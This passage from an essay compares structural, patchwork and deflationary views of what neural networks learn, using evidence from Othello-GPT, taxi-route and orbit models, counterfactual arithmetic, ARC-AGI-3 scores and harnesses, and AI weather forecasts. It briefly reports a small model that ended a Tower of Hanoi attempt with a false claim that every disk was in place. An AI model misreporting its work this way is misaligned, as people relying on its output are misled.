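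Without an edit, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the researchers used boards that no legal game can reach, and the average after the edit was 0.06. No training game could have contained these positions, so memorised continuations do not explain the result. It is strong evidence for the structural view's prediction that altering the internal state changes the output as the rules require.

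The linear probes had failed because of how the researchers described the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, returned to the same network and trained linear probes to report whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for linear probes that reported black or white.

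A little algebra explains the difference. Let m be +1 for the current player's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then m × t, with +1 for black. A linear probe can read m, but it cannot multiply m by t to get the colour. Describing discs by owner instead of colour also made editing easier. Adding a fixed set of numbers to the network's activity changed a disc's owner, with 0.10 errors on average, and a similar addition could erase a disc.

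Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's representation of the board does not account for everything the network does. From about the middle of the game onwards, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions correctly in late positions, with 0.11 errors on average. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several mechanisms for the same task, which partly supports the patchwork view even in the best example of a world model.

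*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the work to seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. Yuan and Søgaard report that the models learned similar features of the board, so the original finding was not limited to one model design. Accuracy was as high as 99% in a test that matches these features to the board without labelled examples.

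The edits give a better reason to trust Othello-GPT's legal moves in unfamiliar games than its test score alone does. They show that it computes moves from an internal representation of the board, even for positions that legal play cannot reach. But the evidence covers only one game with exact rules, on one size of board. Othello-GPT cannot play on a 10 × 10 board, even though the rules would be the same, because it has no symbols for the extra squares.

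### Places and dates in language models

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) that linear probes could recover geographic and chronological features of the world from the internal activity of language models trained on ordinary text. Many people took this as a sign that the models contain something like a map and a timeline.

Li and colleagues point out that a map of places found inside a language model may not have been learned in training. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography. Texts that mention Oslo, for example, probably mention Bergen more often than Naples, so word counts alone place Oslo nearer to Bergen. A probe may find this pattern in the model because it was in the text the model was trained on. To establish that training produced the map, researchers would have to show that no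 equally simple function of the word counts can recover it.

Even a map that meets this condition is only a limited reason to trust the model. A model may contain accurate coordinates for two cities but not use them when someone asks how far apart the cities are. The coordinates also don't show which roads connect the cities.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network had learned roads as well as locations. They took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and generated turn-by-turn directions between them, using a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Some directions followed the shortest path, some followed the path that was shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and some followed random routes. They then trained transformers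 on these sequences to predict the next turn.

The transformers did very well on the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were possible, they usually found the shortest route, and their internal activity seemed to encode the car's location. But when the researchers introduced detours, the models' route planning failed.

A model can predict almost every next step correctly while having recovered little or none of the underlying structure. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified form of the game Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. A program that ignores the grid and gives every column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the state of the game, but its move is legal in more than 99% of all states because a column is rarely full. Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model has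 recovered the whole structure if its possible next steps are always exactly the legal ones.

They therefore compare longer continuations. Two trips that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow the same onward routes, while trips that reach different intersections should allow different ones, even if the same next turn is possible from both. The transformers did badly on these tests. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by each model's directions, and the maps looked little like Manhattan. They included streets that ran in physically impossible directions and flyovers that crossed other streets.

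This is good evidence against the structural view for these particular networks. A detour doesn't change the streets or the rules for driving on them, so a driver with a map could continue from the new intersection. The models' high scores were a reason to trust them on ordinary trips, but not when a road was closed.

The result also weakens arguments based on probes. The taxi models seemed to encode location, just as Othello-GPT encodes the board, but they had no coherent map. A navigation company that checked only the predicted turns and the probe results would have approved the models. It could have found the problem by testing them with road closures, without examining their internals.

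### Orbits without gravity

A year later Keyon Vafa and another group of colleagues asked whether a network that has learned one task can use the same world model for a new one (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). They chose planetary motion because Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict orbits, while Newton's law of gravity can also answer other questions, such as how strong the force on a planet is.

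The researchers simulated ten million solar systems with Newton's laws and turned each one into a sequence of positions. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in new solar systems.

They then trained this network further to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. For our own solar system, they gave it 1% of the true forces as examples, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits given numbers, to find the law that its answers implied. Newton's law is

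F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. As a check, the researchers ran the same procedure on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities as inputs, and the search recovered Newton's law every time.

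Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law of gravity for each sample. They see this as a sign of heuristics that work for one task but not for others. The experiment is strong evidence against a single internal law, but there are two reasons not to conclude more from it.

The training data did not favour Newton over Kepler. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every planet followed an ellipse, and both theories predicted the same positions. If a network had learned Kepler's description perfectly, representing force would not have improved its predictions. If some of the simulated planets had strongly attracted each other, their orbits would have departed from simple ellipses, and a law of force would have improved the network's predictions.

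The comparison with the successful model was also uneven, because that model received the masses, while the transformer had to infer them. A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass. The mass does affect the slight movement of the Sun, but the input recorded positions only to the nearest 0.014 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. Jupiter moves the Sun by about 0.005 of that distance, so even a planet that heavy would leave little trace. The missing masses do not explain the whole failure, however, because three of the five formulas left out distance, which the network had in its input.

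*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, examines why the network failed and considers the cause unclear. It describes a world model as capturing why the next position occurs as well as what it is. An earlier result suggests that built-in structure matters. Vafa and colleagues note that in 2023 Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on orbits, but they had built Newton's laws of motion into its architecture.

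The 2025 study also trained networks on Othello, then trained them further on small data sets in which every board had a random label, 0 or 1. If a network relies on the board when it learns something new, it should give the same label to two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no information, the transformer scored 0.70, about the same as a transformer that had never trained on Othello. Four other designs scored better on this measure after training on Othello, but all five became worse at distinguishing different boards.

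The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves, because training on moves had favoured the distinctions that matter for predicting moves. When the researchers trained them to output the whole board, even their wrong answers often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the correct board.

This does not contradict the edits to Othello-GPT, which show that a network uses the board for the task it trained on. Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks also use the board when they learn another task from a few examples. Networks that tended to rely more on the board did better at new tasks, such as reporting whether black or white has more discs. The researchers' measure can therefore help a company predict which networks will adapt well to a new job.

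### Many heuristics and fractured representations

Language models doing arithmetic are another example of networks with many partial rules. According to Freeborn, a 2024 study by Nikankin and colleagues found that the models combine a "bag of heuristics" rather than memorising sums or learning the general method. For 47 + 38, one heuristic might favour answers in the eighties and another answers that end in 5. Neither is specific enough to give the answer alone, but together they select 85.

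Such a collection of heuristics can be very accurate within the range it covers. It is more general than a lookup table because the same heuristics apply to many sums, but unlike column addition, heuristics that work for numbers in the hundreds may not work for numbers in the billions. A good score on three-digit sums is therefore evidence that the network can do other three-digit sums, but only weak evidence that it can do longer ones.

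In 2025 Kumar and colleagues proposed that training often splits a single ability into separate, redundant fragments and entangles these with fragments of other abilities. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. Such a network may perform its original task perfectly, so an ordinary test would not detect the problem. It would appear when changing or extending one ability disturbs others, or when an unfamiliar case depends on two fragments giving consistent results.

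Freeborn combines findings like these into the leading account of the patchwork view, called the fractured understanding hypothesis. A system has what he calls systematic understanding of a property if it meets four conditions. It must contain an adequate model of part of its subject, and that model must track the property without memorising examples. Stable links must connect the parts of the model to the parts of the subject, and the system must be able to use the model to derive roughly correct predictions. He thinks Othello-GPT and the addition network meet these conditions. He hypothesises that deep learning systems often achieve such understanding, but that it usually consists of local pieces, uses variables that do not match the natural ones, and rarely follows from a few general principles.

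He gives three reasons to expect this. A large network can fit its data with many different patchworks of shortcuts. Gradient descent improves the network in small steps, so it tends to reach a useful set of shortcuts before it reaches a general rule. Once the shortcuts make the loss low, training provides little pressure to replace them. He expects a unified model mainly where something, such as weight decay, favours simplicity and the subject has a simple rule that the network can represent. These conditions make the hypothesis easier to test because they predict which networks should be exceptions.

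Freeborn's small experiment with Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars illustrates how much the available variables matter. He first fitted curves that gave the planet's position in the sky directly from the date. These predicted positions between the recorded dates but did not describe an orbit. He then built in the assumption that Mars follows an ellipse around the Sun, so that training only had to find the ellipse's parameters. This gave a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity, which measures how far an orbit departs from a circle, of 0.096, close to the modern values of about 687 and 0.093. As with the quadratic fitted to the parabola, the fit was informative because a person had supplied the right form.

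The hypothesis directly affects validation, as Freeborn shows using an idea from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis. Votsis calls a theory "monstrous" if its parts are independent claims, so that evidence for one part does not support the others as it would in a unified theory. Once the addition network had learned its circular method, a correct answer to 5 + 4 was some evidence that it would get 60 + 50 right, because one mechanism produced both answers. It was no such evidence while the network had only memorised pairs. Testers who suspect a patchwork therefore have to sample each fragment, and they often do not know where the fragments are.

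In a network built from rectified linear units, the linear pieces of the function join without gaps, so moving an input across a boundary between them changes the slope of the output but does not make the output jump. This weakens one part of Freeborn's explanation, his suggestion that a small change to an input can trigger very different behaviour by pushing it across such a boundary. Sudden failures need some further cause, such as a very steep slope or a final step that turns nearly equal scores into different answers. The evidence for fragments comes from the experiments on taxis, orbits and arithmetic, and does not depend on this point.

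People also rely on fragmentary models. Freeborn gives the example of a physicist who catches a ball without solving any equations. The physicist's implicit model still works for a slightly faster throw but would probably fail on the Moon, where Newton's laws would still give the right answer.

### Whether a world model is enough

Some critics think that even a complete world model would fall short of understanding. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that tracking a system's states and the rules by which they change is not the same as understanding it the way people do. They do not claim that AI systems cannot understand things.

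Their main example comes from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Someone arranges dominoes, which spring back up after they fall, into a machine that tests whether a number is prime, then sets up 641 dominoes as the input and starts it. One domino falls only if the machine finds a divisor, and it never falls. With a world model of the dominoes, a person could predict this by simulating every collision, and could explain it by the fact that no neighbouring domino fell either. A person who understands the machine would say that the domino stays up because 641 is prime.

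Gupta and Pruthi add that a reader can check every step of a proof without grasping why its author chose those steps. In their physics example, someone can picture electrons jumping between the fixed orbits of Niels Bohr's atom without knowing that he introduced those orbits to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies. One could answer that a richer world model might include facts such as "641 is prime" among its states. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if any concept can count as a state, the claim that a system has a world model explains less and becomes harder to refute.

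There is a good case that understanding involves more than simulation, but this matters less for trust. A world model with the correct rules for dominoes would also predict what happens with 643 of them, or after someone removes a domino from the middle. Knowing about primes allows a much shorter prediction that also applies to a machine built from gears, but it would not reveal the effect of the missing domino. Someone deciding whether to rely on a network has more need to know which rules it has learned and whether it uses them in the case at hand.

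## Large language models on altered and new tasks

Researchers worked out the complete method of the network that adds modulo 113, but nobody has done this for a large language model. Testers can still learn something about a model's method from its answers if they pick tasks on which recall and rule-following give different results.

There are two ways to alter a familiar task. One is to change surface details, such as the names and numbers in a well-known word problem, without changing the rule for solving it. The other is to change the rule itself, so that the question looks familiar but the usual answer is wrong.

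### Addition in base 9

Addition in base 9 looks like ordinary base 10 addition, but the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when its sum reaches nine instead of ten. The example below adds 47 and 35 in base 9.

1. In the right-hand column, 7 + 5 makes twelve, which is one nine and three more. Write 3 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 4 + 3 + 1 makes eight, which is less than nine. Write 8.

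The answer is 83 in base 9 and 82 in base 10, so the sum distinguishes a model that applies column addition with the new carrying rule from one that recalls the usual answer. Testers have to choose their sums with care, because any sum that needs no carry in base 9, such as 12 + 34 = 46, has the same answer in both bases. If they drew pairs of two-digit numbers at random, a model that added in base 10 would still get about 24% of them right.

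Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave this task and ten others to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, which were leading models at the time. One task used a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. Others swapped the knights and bishops in chess or retuned the strings of a guitar. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the instructions, since a wrong answer might only mean that a model had misread them. In base 9, for example, they asked for the number that follows a given one (20 comes after 18). GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

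All the models did consistently worse on the altered tasks. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed GPT-4's gap between the original and altered tasks, but the benefit levelled off well before the gap closed. On logic problems, models were right more often when the premises were true in the real world, although the truth of the premises doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows from them.

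A network that used one general method of addition, with the base as just another input, should do about equally well in all these bases. The models did better in more common bases, which counts against the structural view. But they also scored above chance on most altered tasks, and models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the altered one too. A lookup table of base-10 sums would not produce that pattern. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, which is close to the patchwork view.

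Some of the gap may come from difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and a musician asked for a note from a melody in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then convert it. The gap may also understate the effect of unfamiliarity, because base-9 sums appear on the internet and the models may have had some practice at them.

### The pull of probable text

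*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models, because they are trained to predict text, would do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even in a task with exactly one correct answer.

Decoding a simple cipher takes the same steps whatever the message is. For example, if the cipher moves each letter one place along the alphabet, DBU decodes to CAT. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

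Bayes's rule shows how this could happen. The odds of one decoding over another are the odds from the coded letters multiplied by the odds from ordinary text. Suppose the coded letters favour the correct decoding over a near miss by 20 to 1. If the near miss is 100 times more common as text, the combined odds are 20 to 100, so the correct decoding gets a probability of 1/6. If the correct decoding is instead 100 times more common, the odds in its favour are 2,000 to 1. Weighing decodings this way is sensible when some characters may be wrong, as in a smudged message, but it is a fault in a decoder that is supposed to follow the cipher exactly.

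The result supports a moderate form of the deflationary view, since the statistics of ordinary text affected GPT-4's answers even where the instructions fully determined the correct ones. It does not support the claim that GPT-4 had no grasp of the rule, because a model that only guessed likely sentences would almost never produce the correct unlikely one, and GPT-4 did so 13% of the time.

In 2024, researchers at Apple used the other design in a test called GSM-Symbolic. They turned school arithmetic problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers without changing the reasoning required. Accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and generally fell when the numbers changed. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy more, by up to 65% for some models. One problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted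 five.

These experiments used models that are now two or three years old, so their scores do not describe current systems. But the experiments show that a model can score well on a familiar task while depending heavily on the task's familiar form.

### Sudden gains and sudden collapses

Researchers also disagree about how abilities appear as models grow. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models scored close to chance and larger ones suddenly did much better, and called such abilities emergent. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps often come from how testers score the answers.

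Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if every part is right. If the model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, the score rises from 0.1% to 35% and then to 90%. p improves steadily, but someone who sees only the score may think a new ability has appeared. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of the tasks to give partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

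This is a good objection to treating a jump as evidence of a new kind of reasoning. It is less useful to someone who needs complete answers, because for them the model was useless before the jump and is useful now. Smooth improvement also does not show that a model is only collecting correlations, since the network that learned addition modulo 113 built an exact method gradually.

The same arithmetic helps with a later dispute about sudden collapses in performance. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by Apple researchers, tested reasoning models, language models trained to write out long working before they answer, on puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, by moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a simple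 rule produces all of them. On every odd-numbered move, the player shifts the smallest disk to the next peg in a fixed order. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

Adding disks makes the puzzle longer but does not change the rule. The models' performance still began to collapse at seven or eight disks. The eight-disk solution has 255 moves, and the first mistake typically came at about move 40. The ten-disk solution has 1,023, and the first mistake came within about 100 moves. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the models also wrote out less reasoning once the puzzle became too hard, and ordinary language models often did better than reasoning models on the easiest puzzles.

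A constant error rate per move could produce most of this collapse. A model that gets each move wrong with probability 1% completes the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost never with ten. A first mistake between move 40 and move 100 corresponds to an error rate of about 1% to 2.5%. So the fall in the score does not by itself show that a model switched from a general rule to something else at eight disks. The shrinking amount of working is harder to explain this way and suggests that the models' behaviour did change as the puzzles grew.

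Critics of the paper first suspected that the models had run out of space for their answers. The Apple researchers replied that the failures came well within the limit, and the early first mistakes support them. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made a better objection. It asked several of the same models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves, and reported very high accuracy in preliminary tests. The models could evidently state a correct method that they could not carry out by hand for long. (Critics also pointed out that some of the paper's larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution.)

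A deflationist can reasonably reply, however, that the model may have recalled a program for the Tower of Hanoi, since many textbooks contain one. A stronger test would be to change the puzzle's rules so that the textbook program makes illegal moves, and then ask the model for a new program.

These mistakes matter to anyone who relies on the output, whatever causes them. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model with four billion parameters attempted the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, made an illegal move at step 23 and ended after 63 moves with a false claim that every disk was in place. Seven disks need at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six.

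Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the working that models write out, often called a chain of thought. They trained small language models from scratch on invented tasks, such as shifting the letters of a string along the alphabet and rotating their positions, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The models wrote correct steps for strings and combinations of transformations like those in training. Accuracy fell sharply on different transformations, longer strings or unfamiliar formats, although the working often still looked fluent. This is good evidence that fluent working does not guarantee a correct method. It is weaker evidence about models trained on a large part of the internet, for the same reasons that limit other experiments on small networks.

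### Games with unstated rules

All these tests alter familiar tasks. François Chollet holds that networks predict well only near the surface on which their training data lie, and he has instead designed tasks meant to be new to any model. His ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tests consist of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow an unstated rule, and the test-taker has to apply the rule to another grid. As of December 2025, the best commercial model verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

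The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a harder format that works like a video game. The player gets no instructions and has to learn by playing what each action does, what counts as winning and how to win. The games avoid language and require only basic notions, such as what an object is. People solved all 135 games.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, each level is worth

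(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 100 actions where that player needed 10 therefore earns 1% for the level. Someone who finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%, so a low score can hide a good deal of success.

The best score at launch was 0.37%, or 0.50% after ARC Prize revised its figures in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the next models. In July, Alberto wondered in a newsletter article, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, how a model that worked on unsolved mathematics could score only 7.8% on games that most people can play. The patchwork view would predict this kind of unevenness. Alberto added that if the trend continued, models would reach the top of the scale by the end of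 the year.

They did so sooner. In the table, "harness" means the software around a model, which controls what tools the model has and what information carries over between requests.

| 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's usual harness | Harness that keeps earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
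| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Results* has since listed 100.00% for GPT-6.2, released in November, along with 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The list does not name the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 Astra matches the 99.9% run, so the 100.00% score probably also comes from a harness that keeps earlier reasoning.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics of an unfamiliar game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of the game and plan its moves. On 96% of levels, it used fewer actions than the median human tester. Astra's notes are a kind of world model, although they are written text and not the internal activity that a probe reads. Under the usual harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, so its later moves had to depend on them. Researchers could test this directly by changing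 one rule in the notes and seeing whether the next moves change to match.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a language model can find rules it was not given. It fits the deflationary view only if the games were less new to Astra than their designers intended.

### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems are another source of new tasks, since no model can have been trained on their solutions. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. The research organisation Epoch AI ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved 2 of them within a fixed budget.

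A single proof shows that a model can sometimes go beyond the published answers, but people choose which proofs to announce, so the announced proofs don't show how often models succeed. The Epoch run counted failures as well as successes. Its 3% success rate is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, but it is also a reason not to expect a model to solve the next such problem.

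A problem listed as open may already have a published solution that the list's compilers missed. In 2025, people at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature. Even a new proof may combine known techniques in a familiar way. Deflationists can fairly ask how far such a proof was from the training data, but they cannot say that the model repeated the answer.

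### Leaked answers, practice and outside help

A skeptic can attribute a high score to contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers were in the training data. Suppose 30% of a test's questions have leaked and a model answers all of those correctly from memory. If it can solve 60% of the others, it scores 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. That score is accurate for this test but 12 percentage points too high as an estimate of how the model would do on new questions.

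Testers can avoid this by generating new questions, as *BeyondBench* does, or by keeping them secret. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, when a widely used ranking of models adopted many secret and deliberately ambiguous tasks, Chinese open models lost tens of per cent overnight. Contamination may partly explain the drop, but the new tasks were also of a different kind, so the drop does not show how much of the earlier scores came from memory.

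Leaked answers are a poor explanation of the ARC-AGI-3 results, because ARC Prize takes its verified scores from games outside the public set and a player has to respond to what happens in each game.

Training on similar games is a more serious possibility. Unlike earlier models, Claude Opus 5 was developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic could have rewarded the model for exploring and planning in puzzles of the same type, though it has no evidence that the company used the test's own games. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning.

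Witness, a private test by Guanghan Ning, offers some evidence. Like ARC-AGI-3, it uses interactive puzzle games, but Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness. In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of that genre. Witness is only one test and cannot show what Anthropic's data contained, but both the deflationary and the patchwork views predict this pattern.

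Success that comes from practice still has value, however. Practice on many tasks can give a model a method for tasks that were never in its training data, as with transformers that learn functions from a prompt. Similarly, a person who has played many puzzle games learns new ones faster.

Help from the surrounding software, or harness, may explain some scores. ARC Prize built a harness containing as much human knowledge of the games as possible, and its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% for it on the public games. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness and scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In those cases people had found the rules, as the analyst had chosen the quadratic family for the parabola, and the model benefited from their work.

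The harness behind Astra's 99.9% is different. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that it preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. It contains nothing about the rules of any game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six. (The 38.3% that OpenAI reported is nearly five times the official 7.8%, not three times, so the two figures may not cover the same games.)

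In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general settings of this kind if all users can have them, but rejects software made for the test. This distinction is reasonable. If someone removed a person's notes after every move of a game, nobody would treat the score as a measure of that person's ability. But the same parameters produced both of Astra's scores, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* stresses, so anyone who plans to rely on a model has to test it together with the software they will actually use.

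### Which predictions failed

The prediction that language models would keep scoring near zero on tasks designed to be new has failed. Chollet, a critic of the idea that fitting alone produces general intelligence, designed the games to be unlike anything in the training data before models succeeded at them. If deflationists should name in advance the cases they consider far from the training data, this success is evidence against the strong form of their view. Ning's results weaken this evidence, because developers may have made the training data more like the games after the design became public.

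The claim that a model can only return answers already in its data has also failed, unless the new proofs turn out to have been published before. Bender and Koller's prediction about simple sums failed much earlier.

The results on base 9, the cipher and Witness still support a weaker prediction, that accuracy depends on how familiar a task is even when the rule is fully specified. Only the Witness result involves a 2026 model. The strict structural view, which predicts low error wherever the rule holds, does not fit these results either.

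Good scores on one kind of unfamiliar task are also a poor guide to scores on another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small both score 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They score 84% and 82% respectively on ARC-AGI-2, but 72% and 3% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in harness may account for part of this gap, but there was no sign of it in the first two tests. The patchwork view allows for such gaps, but nobody used it to predict which of the two models would fail.

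### Why a score does not measure distance

How far a test is from a model's training data depends on the training data as well as the test. If developers train a new model on thousands of games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, the distance shrinks even though the test is unchanged. A higher score on a hard test may therefore mean that the new model generalises further or that its training data was closer to the test.

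Astra's results support the same point. With the usual harness, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort, and with the other harness it reached 99.9%. Every run used the same parameters, training data and games, so the games were equally far from the training data each time, yet the score more than doubled.

The average score is also imprecise because there are only 135 games. Even if they were a random sample of the games that ARC Prize's designers might make, Hoeffding's inequality would give a 95% margin of about plus or minus 12 percentage points. The sample would still not cover games by other designers, let alone office work or medicine.

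To learn how accuracy changes with a task's distance from the training data, testers have to vary that distance and keep everything else fixed. Wu and colleagues did a rough version of this by comparing common number bases with rare ones. A developer who knows what is in the training data could do it much better by counting how often each type of task occurs there, writing altered versions after training has ended, and publishing accuracy for rare and common types separately.

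## Learned models compared with physical simulations

Outsiders can rarely tell how much a test differs from a language model's training text. This is much easier for weather models, because their main training data are public and anyone can look up the hottest July day in the data for a given place. Meteorologists also run a tuned physical simulation for the same days, so within a week or two people can compare both the learned model's forecast and the simulation's with the actual weather, including on some days that break every record in the training data.

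### Two ways to forecast the weather

A weather simulation starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which combines recent observations with an earlier forecast. It then uses equations of motion and tuned submodels, as a climate model does. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading system. Its products include HRES, a single high-resolution forecast, and an ensemble of 50 forecasts that start from slightly different states. If ten of the 50 give a temperature above 40 °C, the raw probability of that outcome is 20%.

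A learned weather model replaces the equations with a network M that predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the current one:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters. Each output becomes the next input, so 20 runs give a five-day forecast. Most of these networks train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by fitting a simulation to observations. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that the best learned models therefore still depend on simulations, which also supply most of their starting states. A network trained on ERA5 is not given the equations but learns from data that approximately obey them.

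The networks have done very well on standard scores. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* that the learned model GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, a learned ensemble model, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97% of 1,320. These scores are mostly averages over the whole globe and all days, so rare events hardly affect them.

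### Cyclones removed from the training data

The best way to find out whether a network can forecast something stronger than its training examples is to control those examples. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a relatively cheap model to train. ("Gray swan" is their term for an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.)

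Tropical cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. From the 1979 to 2015 data, the researchers removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data and, roughly, the storms of Category 3 to 5. A control set lost the same amount of data but kept the strong cyclones. Two further sets lost strong cyclones only in the Western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. The researchers trained five networks on each of these sets and five on the full data, then tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all with pressures below 970 hectopascals in ERA5.

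Networks trained on the full data or the control set forecast the storms fairly well, although they tended to underestimate their strength. Networks trained without any strong cyclones failed to forecast strong ones. When a forecast began before a storm became strong, the predicted pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When it began with a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the network predicted that the storm would weaken. The usual tests would not have revealed this failure, because these networks did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of storms.

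Removing the strong cyclones of only one ocean from the training data harmed the forecasts much less. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific storms still forecast that such storms would intensify, and they matched the fully trained networks on three of the 13 storms tested there. Some of what they had learned about strong cyclones in other oceans also applied in the Western Pacific, even though the input implicitly reveals the location.

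The networks that failed had been trained on many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals, but those storms have a different relationship between pressure and wind. The training data lacked storms that combined very low pressure with the structure of a tropical cyclone. A critic who measured distance from the training data by pressure alone would therefore have wrongly classed the Category 5 storms as familiar.

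Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Away from the surface, the winds around a cyclone approximately satisfy

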